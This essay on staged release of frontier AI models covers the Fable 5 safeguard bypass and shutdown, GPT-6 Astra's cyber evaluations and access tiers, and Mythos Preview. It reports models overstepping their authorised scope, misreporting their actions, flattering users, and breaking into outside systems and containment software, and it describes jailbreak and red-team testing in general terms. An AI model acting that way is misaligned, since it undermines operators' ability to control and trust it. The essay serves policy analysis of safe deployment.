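Trusted customers are poor at finding jailbreaks, but they are well placed to find false alarms because they do ordinary work. In *GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI describing the GPT-5.6 preview as partly a test of whether legitimate users could still work normally. This alone is a modest reason to limit early access, since customers who hit false alarms after a wide release have every reason to complain. A developer can also release the model widely with strict safeguards and relax them as it learns which ones are unnecessary.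 OpenAI planned to do this with Astra, and expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended. This stages the release by function instead of by user, because everyone can have the model while some of its functions remain blocked.

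## What wide release revealed after thorough testing: Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The company and outside testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards. Within three days, researchers at Amazon had found a way past the safeguards, the US government had imposed export controls, and Anthropic had taken the model offline.

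The release of Claude Fable 5 comes closer than any other to testing Stein-Perlman's argument. Anthropic knew that the model was dangerous, had worked unusually hard on jailbreak resistance, and monitored how people used it, so by that argument a narrow stage should have revealed little more. The test is imperfect because Anthropic had been offering a closely related model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected security teams since April through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic also blocked Fable 5's most dangerous functions in the public release, so it had staged the release by function, though not by user.

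### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic launched two products that day from the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for everyone, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, was for the security teams and infrastructure companies in Project Glasswing. Anthropic believed that the model could make cyberattacks substantially easier and cheaper without safeguards, which left no safety buffer in cybersecurity.

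Fable 5 passes risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing one. A legitimate user still gets a fairly good answer. If the classifiers work, an attacker gets nothing that Opus 4.8 did not already offer, so *h* in the formula is zero for those subjects.

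In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The rate varied a lot between users because Anthropic redirected most questions about biology and chemistry, so a biologist would have constantly gotten answers from the weaker model.

Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to react to many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, so that someone who gets slightly past them should still not reach dangerous help. According to SecurityBrief UK, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual uses such as exploit development, low-risk dual uses, and benign uses. Fable 5 is meant to block the first two, and the margin extends the blocking to work that is unlikely to be dangerous. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said the company was "deliberately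 more conservative" at launch and that she expected unnecessary redirections to decline as testing continued after release.

Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days. This lets it look for new jailbreaks and for attacks spread over many requests.

### What testers had found before launch

In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards. It offered rewards to outsiders who could break them, and more than 1,000 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak. One outside partner sent Fable 5 single requests for help with planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences. The model complied with none of them, even when the partner tried each of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

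Anthropic's own results were also good, though limited. The classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks, but nobody tried to evade them in that test. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that could make up to 400 attempts at a short task and start again whenever the safeguards blocked it. Fable 5 resisted this attacker better than earlier models did. Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreaks on complex, realistic tasks, but it did not say the same about simple ones.

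The least reassuring result came from the UK's AI Security Institute, which made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. That progress, together with the institute's record with GPT-5.6, was reason to expect it to find one in Fable 5 with more time. Anthropic launched the model anyway, and acknowledged that it probably could not rule out universal jailbreaks. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale.

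Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the US government took part in the testing. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected.

Some customers also had early access, but they mostly tested how useful the model was. The payments company Stripe, for example, used it to update a 50-million-line codebase in a day. Like the trusted businesses in the earlier calculation, these customers were unlikely to come across a jailbreak.

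### From Amazon's report to the redeployment

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and was among the first Glasswing partners. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found the bypass while testing the newly released Fable 5 and promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials suggested he take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

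Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take the model down, with no details of the threat.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a directive that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without government approval. It applied to foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. Security teams using Mythos 5 to protect their systems also lost access, although the bypass concerned only Fable 5.

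Herrera and Nolan call this the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told them that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", because the legal powers it relied on were never meant for publicly accessible AI systems.

Senior technical staff from Anthropic went to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks were deadlocked. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after almost 19 days offline.

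The model came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, and the company expects the rare answer that gets through to be too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also interrupts ordinary programmers more often than before during harmless coding and debugging. No developer knows how to build safeguards that nobody can bypass. The press reported during the shutdown that officials wanted such safeguards, but the government accepted much weaker ones.

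### How serious the bypass was

With the bypass, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic judged this minor. It tested less capable models on the same work and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

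If that is right, the bypass added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. If the classifiers had worked as intended, the request would have gone to Opus 4.8, which was capable of finding the same flaws.

However, the comparison used vulnerabilities that Anthropic described as simple and, in its first statement, as already known. Weak and strong models will both do well on easy targets, so equal results can't show whether the technique would have given an attacker more help against a difficult target, where Fable 5 would outperform Haiku 4.5. To assess that, outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's judgement that the bypass reached only into the safety margin.

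Administration officials took the possibility more seriously, maintaining that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. One told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they fell short of Mythos's level. On this view, the danger depends on how capable the model behind the safeguards is, even if the first thing someone gets out of it is trivial. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, wrote that the issue was serious but "should be easily resolved".

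The government's reaction is still a poor measure of how serious the bypass was. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. According to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, amid concern about which organisations had access to Mythos.

Most of the outside experts who spoke publicly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. She thought the help Fable 5 had given was the kind defenders need from any AI model. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported more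 than 40 signatures, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 a day later. The letter, as quoted by the trade publication SC Media, argued that such models are "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

These experts know the subject, but they were not neutral. Many of them defend systems for a living and wanted the model back, and Moussouris had received the report from Anthropic. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation may be a more reliable source, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. Its researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, but that verdict is public only through Anthropic's account. On balance, the evidence suggests that this bypass did little to help attackers, though it is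 less clear how much further someone could have taken it.

### A shared scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to settle such a question. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already widely available, including weaker models.
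- Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill and effort an attacker needs to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily someone could find or obtain the technique.

The first criterion is close to *h* because it excludes harm that attackers could already do. Under this criterion, the same jailbreak becomes less severe as other companies' models catch up.

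Amazon's bypass shows why it matters how assessors combine the four scores. By Anthropic's account, it would score near zero on capability gain and low on breadth. But company officials also described the bypass as relatively simple, and Amazon had found it within about two days, so it might score high on the other two. Adding the scores could make the bypass look moderately serious, while multiplying them would make the result negligible because the capability gain is near zero. Anthropic did not specify a method in its first outline.

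A scale also needs common definitions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* notes that the partners are working on a standard definition of "universal jailbreak". The definition in Anthropic's earlier reward programme relied on fixed questions about weapons, so it would not transfer easily to hacking.

Anthropic promises to begin protective measures against the most severe jailbreaks, such as those that attackers are using against power grids or banks, as soon as it has confirmed their severity. It is setting up a round-the-clock team to watch for reports and a programme through which security researchers can submit possible jailbreaks. But Anthropic would still do much of the scoring, and it has an obvious interest in low scores for its own model. A severity scale would make it easier to see where people disagree, and it might have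 given officials a reason to wait in June, but someone independent would have to be able to check the scores.

### Would a narrow stage have paid?

Thousands of hours of testing missed a flaw that one team at Amazon found in about two days. This supports having a narrow stage, because wide access was not strictly necessary to find the flaw. Amazon's researchers were not ordinary users, and Anthropic already trusted their company with Mythos Preview. Anthropic could have given the finished Fable 5 to them and a few similar teams a week early and asked them to attack it. But nobody could have known in advance that Amazon was the right company to ask, and a wide release lets every capable team try at once.

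The two months of Project Glasswing could not show whether Fable 5's safeguards would hold, because a limited release tests only the version its users have. Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview for the security work that Fable 5 is supposed to block, so they had little reason to look for ways around such blocking. Anthropic was also still developing Fable 5's classifiers during those months. The limited release did give Anthropic time to build safeguards and showed what skilled users could do with the model.

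The opposing case is that the testers had not really failed. They were looking mainly for universal jailbreaks and for answers to plainly harmful requests. Nobody had reported a universal jailbreak in Fable 5 when Anthropic restored the model, and Anthropic had told the public to expect some jailbreaks. A narrow stage that found this jailbreak would have prevented almost no misuse, because other models offered the same help. With *h* close to zero, the formula gives a negative value for a narrow stage of any length. If the flaw had been worse, withdrawing the model, as Anthropic did, would still have limited attackers to about three days of access.

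This reading is the stronger one on misuse, but it leaves out the shutdown, which left customers without access for almost 19 days. Suppose a one-week stage with expert attackers has a 60% chance of finding the bypass, and that finding it prevents the shutdown. On average, the stage would avoid 11.4 days offline (0.6 × 19) and delay release by seven days, so in hindsight it is worthwhile.

But before the launch, Anthropic didn't know that the flaw existed or how the government would respond. The one-week stage would have been worth the delay only if the chance of such a shutdown was at least 61% (7 / 11.4), which would have seemed implausibly high in early June. For a two-day stage with the same chance of finding the flaw, the threshold is about 18%. Both figures are probably somewhat too high, because losing a model that people have started to rely on is worse than waiting equally long for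 its release.

The calculation also assumes that Anthropic would have fixed the flaw, which is doubtful. Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass before it told the government. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had dismissed the problem as isolated, and that the shutdown would not have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix it or paused access. Anthropic thought the finding was close to harmless, and might have thought the same during a narrow release stage. In that case, more time with testers would have changed nothing. An earlier agreement about which jailbreaks require a fix might have kept the model online.

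Anthropic has since promised US agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that the agencies can test both before wide release. This provides some of the benefit of a narrow stage without giving customers access. But eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the company released the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, without pre-release testing by the AI Security Institute. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the institute was the only outside tester it credited with progress towards a universal jailbreak.

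### Two problems that were not jailbreaks

In September 2026, OpenAI caught a different kind of problem in GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, before any customer had the model. OpenAI's researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report recounted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). The company had planned to release the model in October. It confirmed the cancellation on Monday 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference (*OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

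*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) identifies two evaluations on which the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra. One measured whether a model stayed within the scope its user had authorised, and the other measured whether it accurately reported what it had done. In testing, the model used outside tools and services beyond its assignment without asking permission, and gave misleading accounts of its actions.

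Internal testing is well suited to finding such faults because they appear during ordinary work, so testers don't have to think like attackers. OpenAI could also compare the results with those of a model already on sale. It had a strong reason to look for them, because it had recently admitted that its agents had broken into outside systems.

The decision was still partly a matter of judgement. In ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describes a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and "avoiding laziness" when a task gets hard. A limited release might have shown how often the problem affected real customers, but OpenAI already knew enough to withhold the model from all of them.

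The GPT-4o update of April 2025 went wrong later in the process, even though OpenAI had first tried it on a small group of users in an A/B test, which compared their reactions with everyone else's. By OpenAI's account, those users seemed to like the update, and its standard test results also looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for excessive flattery and relied on the favourable results. It released the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later, after users had complained publicly.

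OpenAI's small trial gave a misleading result because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattering answers. The group was not obviously too small or too friendly, and a trial with ten times as many users would have produced the same misleading result with greater precision. OpenAI had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have encouraged the flattery.

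OpenAI afterwards planned to treat behaviour problems as possible grounds for blocking a launch, and to add an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model and comment on it before release. Written comments can reveal a problem that nobody thought to measure, but they help only if the company is willing to delay a launch because of them.

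## Large capability jumps and the phased release of GPT-6 Astra

Stein-Perlman argued against staging but made an exception for models near the danger threshold, where a small advance might be enough for a catastrophe. GPT-6 Astra is an extreme example of such a model. OpenAI rates it at the highest cybersecurity level in its framework, and it improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by far more than Stein-Perlman thought typical in 2024.

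### Jump size and distance from danger

The size of a model's improvement doesn't show how close the model is to being dangerous. On the earlier scale, where danger begins at 600, a model that improves tenfold from 10 to 100 is still far from dangerous, while one that improves by only 18%, from 550 to 650, has crossed the threshold. A large jump is most worrying when the developer doesn't know how far away the threshold is, because it is more likely than a small one to cross it.

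Small gains can matter so much near the threshold partly because a serious attack usually has many steps. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps in a row and any failure ends it. If a model's success rate per step rises ten percentage points, from 50% to 60%, its chance of completing the attack rises from about one in a million to about one in 27,000, which is still useless to an attacker. The same ten-point gain from 85% to 95% raises the chance from 4% to 36%.

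Real models can often retry a failed step, so the arithmetic underestimates weak models. But long failure followed by a quick rise does occur in practice. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes a significant improvement on complex private challenges that models had almost always failed before. A developer that counts only completed attacks gets little warning of such a change. It gets more warning if it counts the steps a model completes, as the AI Security Institute does in its simulated attacks.

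### How a jump weakens the other protections

A jump can also undermine the practices that are supposed to make staging unnecessary, starting with the tests. Evaluators design tests for current models, and hard tests take time to build. The AI Security Institute took five months to build Zero Energy, its simulated company network. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, they grow about 2.6-fold in five months, even without an unusually large jump.

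Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was one sign of this problem. Astra scored 39.0% on the version that OpenAI rebuilt with recent flaws, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. That score leaves room to measure improvement in the next model.

A capability jump can also make threat models out of date, because they contain assumptions about which attackers can afford an operation and which steps need an expert. In Zero Energy, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its simulated networks. A threat model that assumes attackers must supply working tools would underestimate a novice using one of these AI models. OpenAI's threat model for Astra does cover both small and well-funded operations.

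Developers tune safeguards using the behaviour of earlier models. In tests before release, OpenAI found that its misuse monitor performed about as well as it had for GPT-5.5. This is reassuring about familiar kinds of misuse, but some of the test cases came from real customer traffic produced by weaker models. OpenAI added synthetic examples of behaviour it had not yet seen, and their value depends on how well its staff anticipated what a stronger model would do.

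Past incidents also become a poorer guide after a large capability jump. If Sol could not carry out a certain attack, months without that attack are no evidence of how well the safeguards would stop Astra from helping with it. OpenAI concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which a different model carried out during internal testing. This is evidence that the safeguards would stop a repeat of that incident, but a more capable model might get in another way.

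In the formula, these effects multiply. The careful developer had *m* = 0.05, *g* = 0.1 and *h* = 1,000, and a 30-day narrow stage was worth −243. Suppose a jump doubles the chance that the tests miss something, doubles the chance that the safeguards fail, and triples the harm. The expected harm is then 12 times as large, and the stage is worth +384. Tripling *h* alone would bring the value only to −129, and doubling *m* and *g* but not *h* would bring it to −72. Moderate increases in all three can therefore justify a stage even when an increase in any one of them alone would not.

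### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

Sol and Astra were given many of the same hacking tests, so the jump in capability between them can be measured. Irregular ran FrontierCyber, CyScenarioBench and the evasion tasks, OpenAI ran Sandbox Bench, and the AI Security Institute ran Zero Energy.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, challenges solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
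| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Sandbox Bench, targets broken | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Evasion tasks, average success | 51% | 52% |
| Zero Energy, completed runs solved | none | 11 of 11 |

In Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, the products keep their normal defences, and nobody tells the model where to look. Astra's successes included finding a previously unknown flaw in a widely used open-source database that let it run its own code on the server.

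Irregular sorts the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions were not very accurate. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. So it is unclear how much harder the seven Elite challenges are, and how reassuring it is that Astra failed all of them.

Sandbox Bench consists of software similar to what OpenAI uses to contain its own systems. Astra broke four of the five runtimes (programs that execute other code), five of the 14 file parsers and one of the three proxies that control outgoing traffic. All but one of the flaws in the benchmark were previously unknown. Twenty-two targets are a small sample, but if the two models were equally capable, a gap this wide would occur by chance only about once in 250 comparisons.

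Depending on the test, Astra's success rate was 2.5 times Sol's, ten times Sol's, or 100% where Sol's was zero. These results are compatible, because the same improvement can look small on a test with many impossible tasks and enormous on one that is too hard for the weaker model but not for the stronger one. A developer therefore can't measure a jump on one benchmark and compare it with a safety buffer measured on another.

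#### The Zero Energy test

The most striking comparison comes from Zero Energy, a network that the AI Security Institute built with the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, and the network follows many recommended defensive practices.

Astra broke in on all 11 runs that finished. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Sol, the control, failed every time. If the runs were independent, 11 successes out of 11 are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 76%.

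In mid-November, the institute gave the same test to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, and the model succeeded in all 12 runs. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's successful runs had a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

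The test gave the attacker three advantages: no cyber safeguards, a head start and no security team watching. The missing security team may matter most, because without one the test didn't measure evasion, the skill of avoiding detection. Evasion was the only hacking skill in Irregular's results at which Astra was hardly better than Sol. The test is therefore much better as evidence that Astra surpasses Sol than as a forecast of how often Astra would get into a well-guarded company.

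OpenAI did not have these results in September, when it had to judge the size of the jump from its own tests and those run by Irregular and other outside testers.

### Are large jumps still rare?

Most releases still don't advance the frontier much. On 22 September, OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper alternative to Astra, and GPT-6 Luna, which is faster and cheaper still. It rated both High rather than Critical in cybersecurity and gave them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts. Withholding them from the public would have done little to stop hackers, who could already try to get past the safeguards of a stronger model. Stein-Perlman's premise holds up well when judged by the number of releases.

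There is also evidence of gradual progress up to early 2026. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. The models got further when given more computing power, and each tenfold increase added about the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker can therefore make up for some of an older model's weakness by spending more, so the practical gain from a new model is smaller than a comparison at equal budgets suggests.

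The largest capability jumps came after that. The institute found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did far better on cyber tests than expected from earlier trends, according to The Verge Today's *AI cybersecurity updates for MDASH, Mythos, and GPT-5.5* (2026). Astra followed in September, with the gains over Sol described above. After the Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

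Several above-trend releases in one year could mean that large jumps have become common or that the trend is now steeper. The difference hardly matters for a decision about staging, because in both cases the gap between the best model on sale and the next one is wide enough that a delay can keep valuable capabilities from an attacker.

The premise still has to be checked separately in each field. In biology, Astra was barely ahead of Sol on many tests and behind on some. On a SecureBio test of pathogen knowledge, Sol scored 66.5% and Astra 65.9%, and the two were almost identical at predicting which variants of a viral shell would work. Astra did improve on Sol in longer tasks, such as reproducing published biological AI models, where it reached 83% of the original performance and Sol reached 69%. But no change in biology resembled the one in hacking, which is a stronger reason to restrict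 a model's cyber functions than to keep the whole model from the public.

Small jumps also matter once a model is past the threshold. OpenAI rated both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra Critical, and both solved Zero Energy every time. But at the median costs, an attacker with $10,000 and no safeguards to get past could afford about 23 runs with GPT-6 Astra and almost 60 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Critical is the highest rating, so a developer that uses the rating to decide when staging is necessary would miss this difference.

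### From the August warning to wide access

OpenAI spent much longer preparing Astra than limiting who could use it. After the Hugging Face incident, the company paused some training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, while it strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. It then continued with smaller-scale work. On 7 August, OpenAI warned that Astra might be Critical, a conclusion it had reached only the night before, and paused the internal work that did not meet its new security requirements.

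OpenAI held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August. On 1 September, it designated Astra Critical. It was still holding back some smaller experiments then, but had decided that the safeguards were good enough for a release.

OpenAI had also introduced Astra gradually to its own staff. Before employees could use it widely as a coding agent, the model had to pass a set of alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use. This was internal deployment, not staged release, but OpenAI modelled the system that monitors the public version for unauthorised actions on the one it had been using internally.

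OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, 27 days after the warning. Press reports at launch said paying customers would get access in one to several days. The Dreamers' *OpenAI / GPT-6 Astra* reports that developers could later use the model through OpenAI's API with standard rate limits.

The first organisations had access with the full set of cyber safeguards in place, so their use could show whether the safeguards interrupted normal work, but not what would happen if more people had the dangerous functions. A few days is also very little time for anyone to find a universal jailbreak by accident.

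Whether this was too short depends on what the 27 days of preparation had achieved. In the earlier example of a known danger, a 30-day stage was clearly worthwhile with *p* at 0.1, but it would not have been if extra testing had first brought *p* below about 0.026. OpenAI could cite better refusals and four private testing companies that found no severe jailbreak. But the AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every round of its tests on GPT-5.6, so a claimed failure rate below 3% would be hard to defend for expert attackers, though more plausible for amateurs. OpenAI dealt with the remaining risk mostly by continuing to restrict certain functions after releasing the model to everyone.

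### What each tier allows

Ordinary customers can use Astra for general work, including programming, but OpenAI's monitors block much of the work that could lead to an attack. They block large-scale searches for software flaws and the development of exploits that chain several flaws together.

Vetted defenders can get broader access than the standard version through Daybreak Blue. OpenAI planned to open advanced cyber work to a small group of testers first and then to these defenders. Organisations can apply for their teams. Individuals can apply after verifying their identity, but they get only the standard version unless they also turn on extra account security. The security requirement makes sense because anyone who took over a defender's account would get the defender's permissions. OpenAI is also restricting access for high-risk organisations and in high-risk jurisdictions.

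The system card gives the share of test tasks that each model completes with and without this access:

| Task | Sol, standard | Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a trial exploit to confirm a flaw | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks to test defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Daybreak Blue, both models also complete every task in a set on finding, analysing and patching flaws. The two models' scores are similar even though Astra is much better at hacking, so these percentages mostly reflect which work OpenAI permits. They don't show how much more damage someone could do with Astra through permitted work.

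Safeguards still apply under Daybreak Blue. In a separate evaluation of arbitrary cyber requests, which go beyond authorised defence, Astra fully completed only 3.5% with this access. Monitoring continues, and OpenAI still blocks the most dangerous categories of help, so Daybreak Blue does not give every approved defender access to all the capabilities Astra had in Zero Energy.

Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Anthropic also keeps the most cyber-capable configurations of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 behind separate access tiers, and that Google does the same for Gemini 3.8 Flash. This makes OpenAI's restrictions more useful, since an attacker OpenAI turns away can't simply buy the same functions elsewhere.

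### Staging by user and by function

Staging by user disadvantages everyone who is waiting, including people who want help with a spreadsheet and would never ask about hacking, while staging by function mainly affects people who need the closed functions, such as security researchers.

Because staging by function costs less, a developer can keep it up longer. In the earlier example of a known danger, each day of delay cost 10 units and the best length for the stage was about 53 days. If closing only the cyber functions costs a twentieth as much, or 0.5 units a day, and everything else stays the same, the best length is about 105 days and the value of the stage rises from about 970 to about 1,660.

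That calculation holds attackers' exposure at 2% of normal, but staging by function is weakest at limiting that exposure. Anyone with a public account can use a jailbreak, and if it works on the closed functions, that person has something close to the full model. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's restrictions in this way, although what they obtained was probably minor. OpenAI blocks exploit development for the public with refusals, classifiers and account bans, which are the safeguards a jailbreak is meant to defeat. Staging by function therefore adds little protection if those safeguards fail, whereas staging by user limits the damage even if they fail completely, because people without an account can't use a jailbreak.

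Function limits still help against people who aren't skilled enough to get past them, and they can include a safety margin like the one in Fable 5.

Daybreak combines the two methods. The public has the model without certain functions, and OpenAI opens those functions to successive groups of vetted users. Public access to Astra was staged by user only for the first few days. After that, protection against outsiders depended almost entirely on *g*, the chance that the safeguards fail.

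### What should open the next stage

In its system card for Astra, OpenAI says it aims to allow more advanced defensive work over time, with more precise safeguards and stronger verification, accountability and monitoring. The card does not tie the next expansion of access to a test score, a period without incidents or a finding by outside testers.

The standard for launching was somewhat clearer. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided that Astra met the standard. They relied on an internal report that OpenAI published only in summary, because the details could help attackers. That is a fair reason for secrecy, but outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI interprets "sufficiently" the same way for Astra and the next model.

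Before widening public access, OpenAI could usefully require outside experts to spend a set number of hours attacking the complete system's safeguards from ordinary accounts, which it would ban as usual. It already measures how much of its hacking ability a model keeps under a jailbreak, so it could judge what they find. The number of hours matters because a short test could easily miss weaknesses. In Anthropic's older classifier design, finding a universal jailbreak took 27 hours on average. If Astra's safeguards were no better and discoveries came at random, testers would have only about a 2.5% chance of going 100 hours without finding one. Finding none in 100 hours would therefore be good evidence of an improvement, but a ten-hour test would be too short to show much.

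Before opening Daybreak Blue to more defenders, OpenAI needs evidence about the people who already have it. Suppose it has given access to 300 teams and detected no misuse. By a standard statistical rule, the rate of misuse could still be as high as about 3 divided by 300, or 1%, with 95% confidence. If OpenAI then admitted 10,000 similar teams, as many as 100 of them might misuse the model. If its monitoring catches only half of misusers, that upper limit doubles to 200. A clean record in a small programme therefore justifies a moderate expansion, perhaps to a thousand teams, but not immediate access for everyone who can verify their identity. The record is weaker evidence if the first teams were the most trustworthy applicants.

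The decision to expand access should also depend on what others release. If another company offers the same functions without restrictions, or someone releases the weights of an equally capable model, attackers gain less from Astra and *h* falls. Keeping the functions closed would then mostly inconvenience defenders. A new version of Astra would be a reason to check again before expanding access, because evidence that the safeguards hold applies much less well to a stronger model than evidence that vetted users are trustworthy.

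## Giving defenders access before attackers

In Stein-Perlman's argument, a narrow stage lets a developer learn about its own model. It can also give other people time to prepare. If the maintainers of important software get a model that is good at finding flaws, and get it a few months before attackers have one, they can fix the flaws first. This early access is useful even when the developer has good testing, a safety buffer, jailbreak resistance and monitoring, because none of those fixes other people's software.

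Giving defenders early access would help even if the developer's safeguards prevented all misuse of its own model, because other companies will later reach the same capability and some will publish the weights. Attackers can then use those models against any flaws that defenders haven't fixed.

Perfect safeguards would also block much defensive work, so defenders need functions that the public doesn't have. A developer with good safeguards can give defenders these functions through trusted access without delaying public release, as Anthropic tried to do with Mythos 5 in June 2026. In April, Anthropic had no safeguards it trusted for this, so it could give defenders a head start only by denying access to everyone else.

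### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

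Claude Mythos Preview was far better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at turning flaws into working attacks. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine that Mozilla, the browser's maker, had already fixed. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits.

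Another test covered about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash each model could cause on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached level three once and went no higher. Mythos Preview reached level five, full control over what the program does next, on ten targets. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit in the morning. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives this skill at building exploits as one of the main reasons for the limited release.

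The model gained this ability through general improvements in coding and reasoning, without being specifically trained for it. Every rival is working on the same improvements, so Anthropic had good reason to expect that others would soon catch up.

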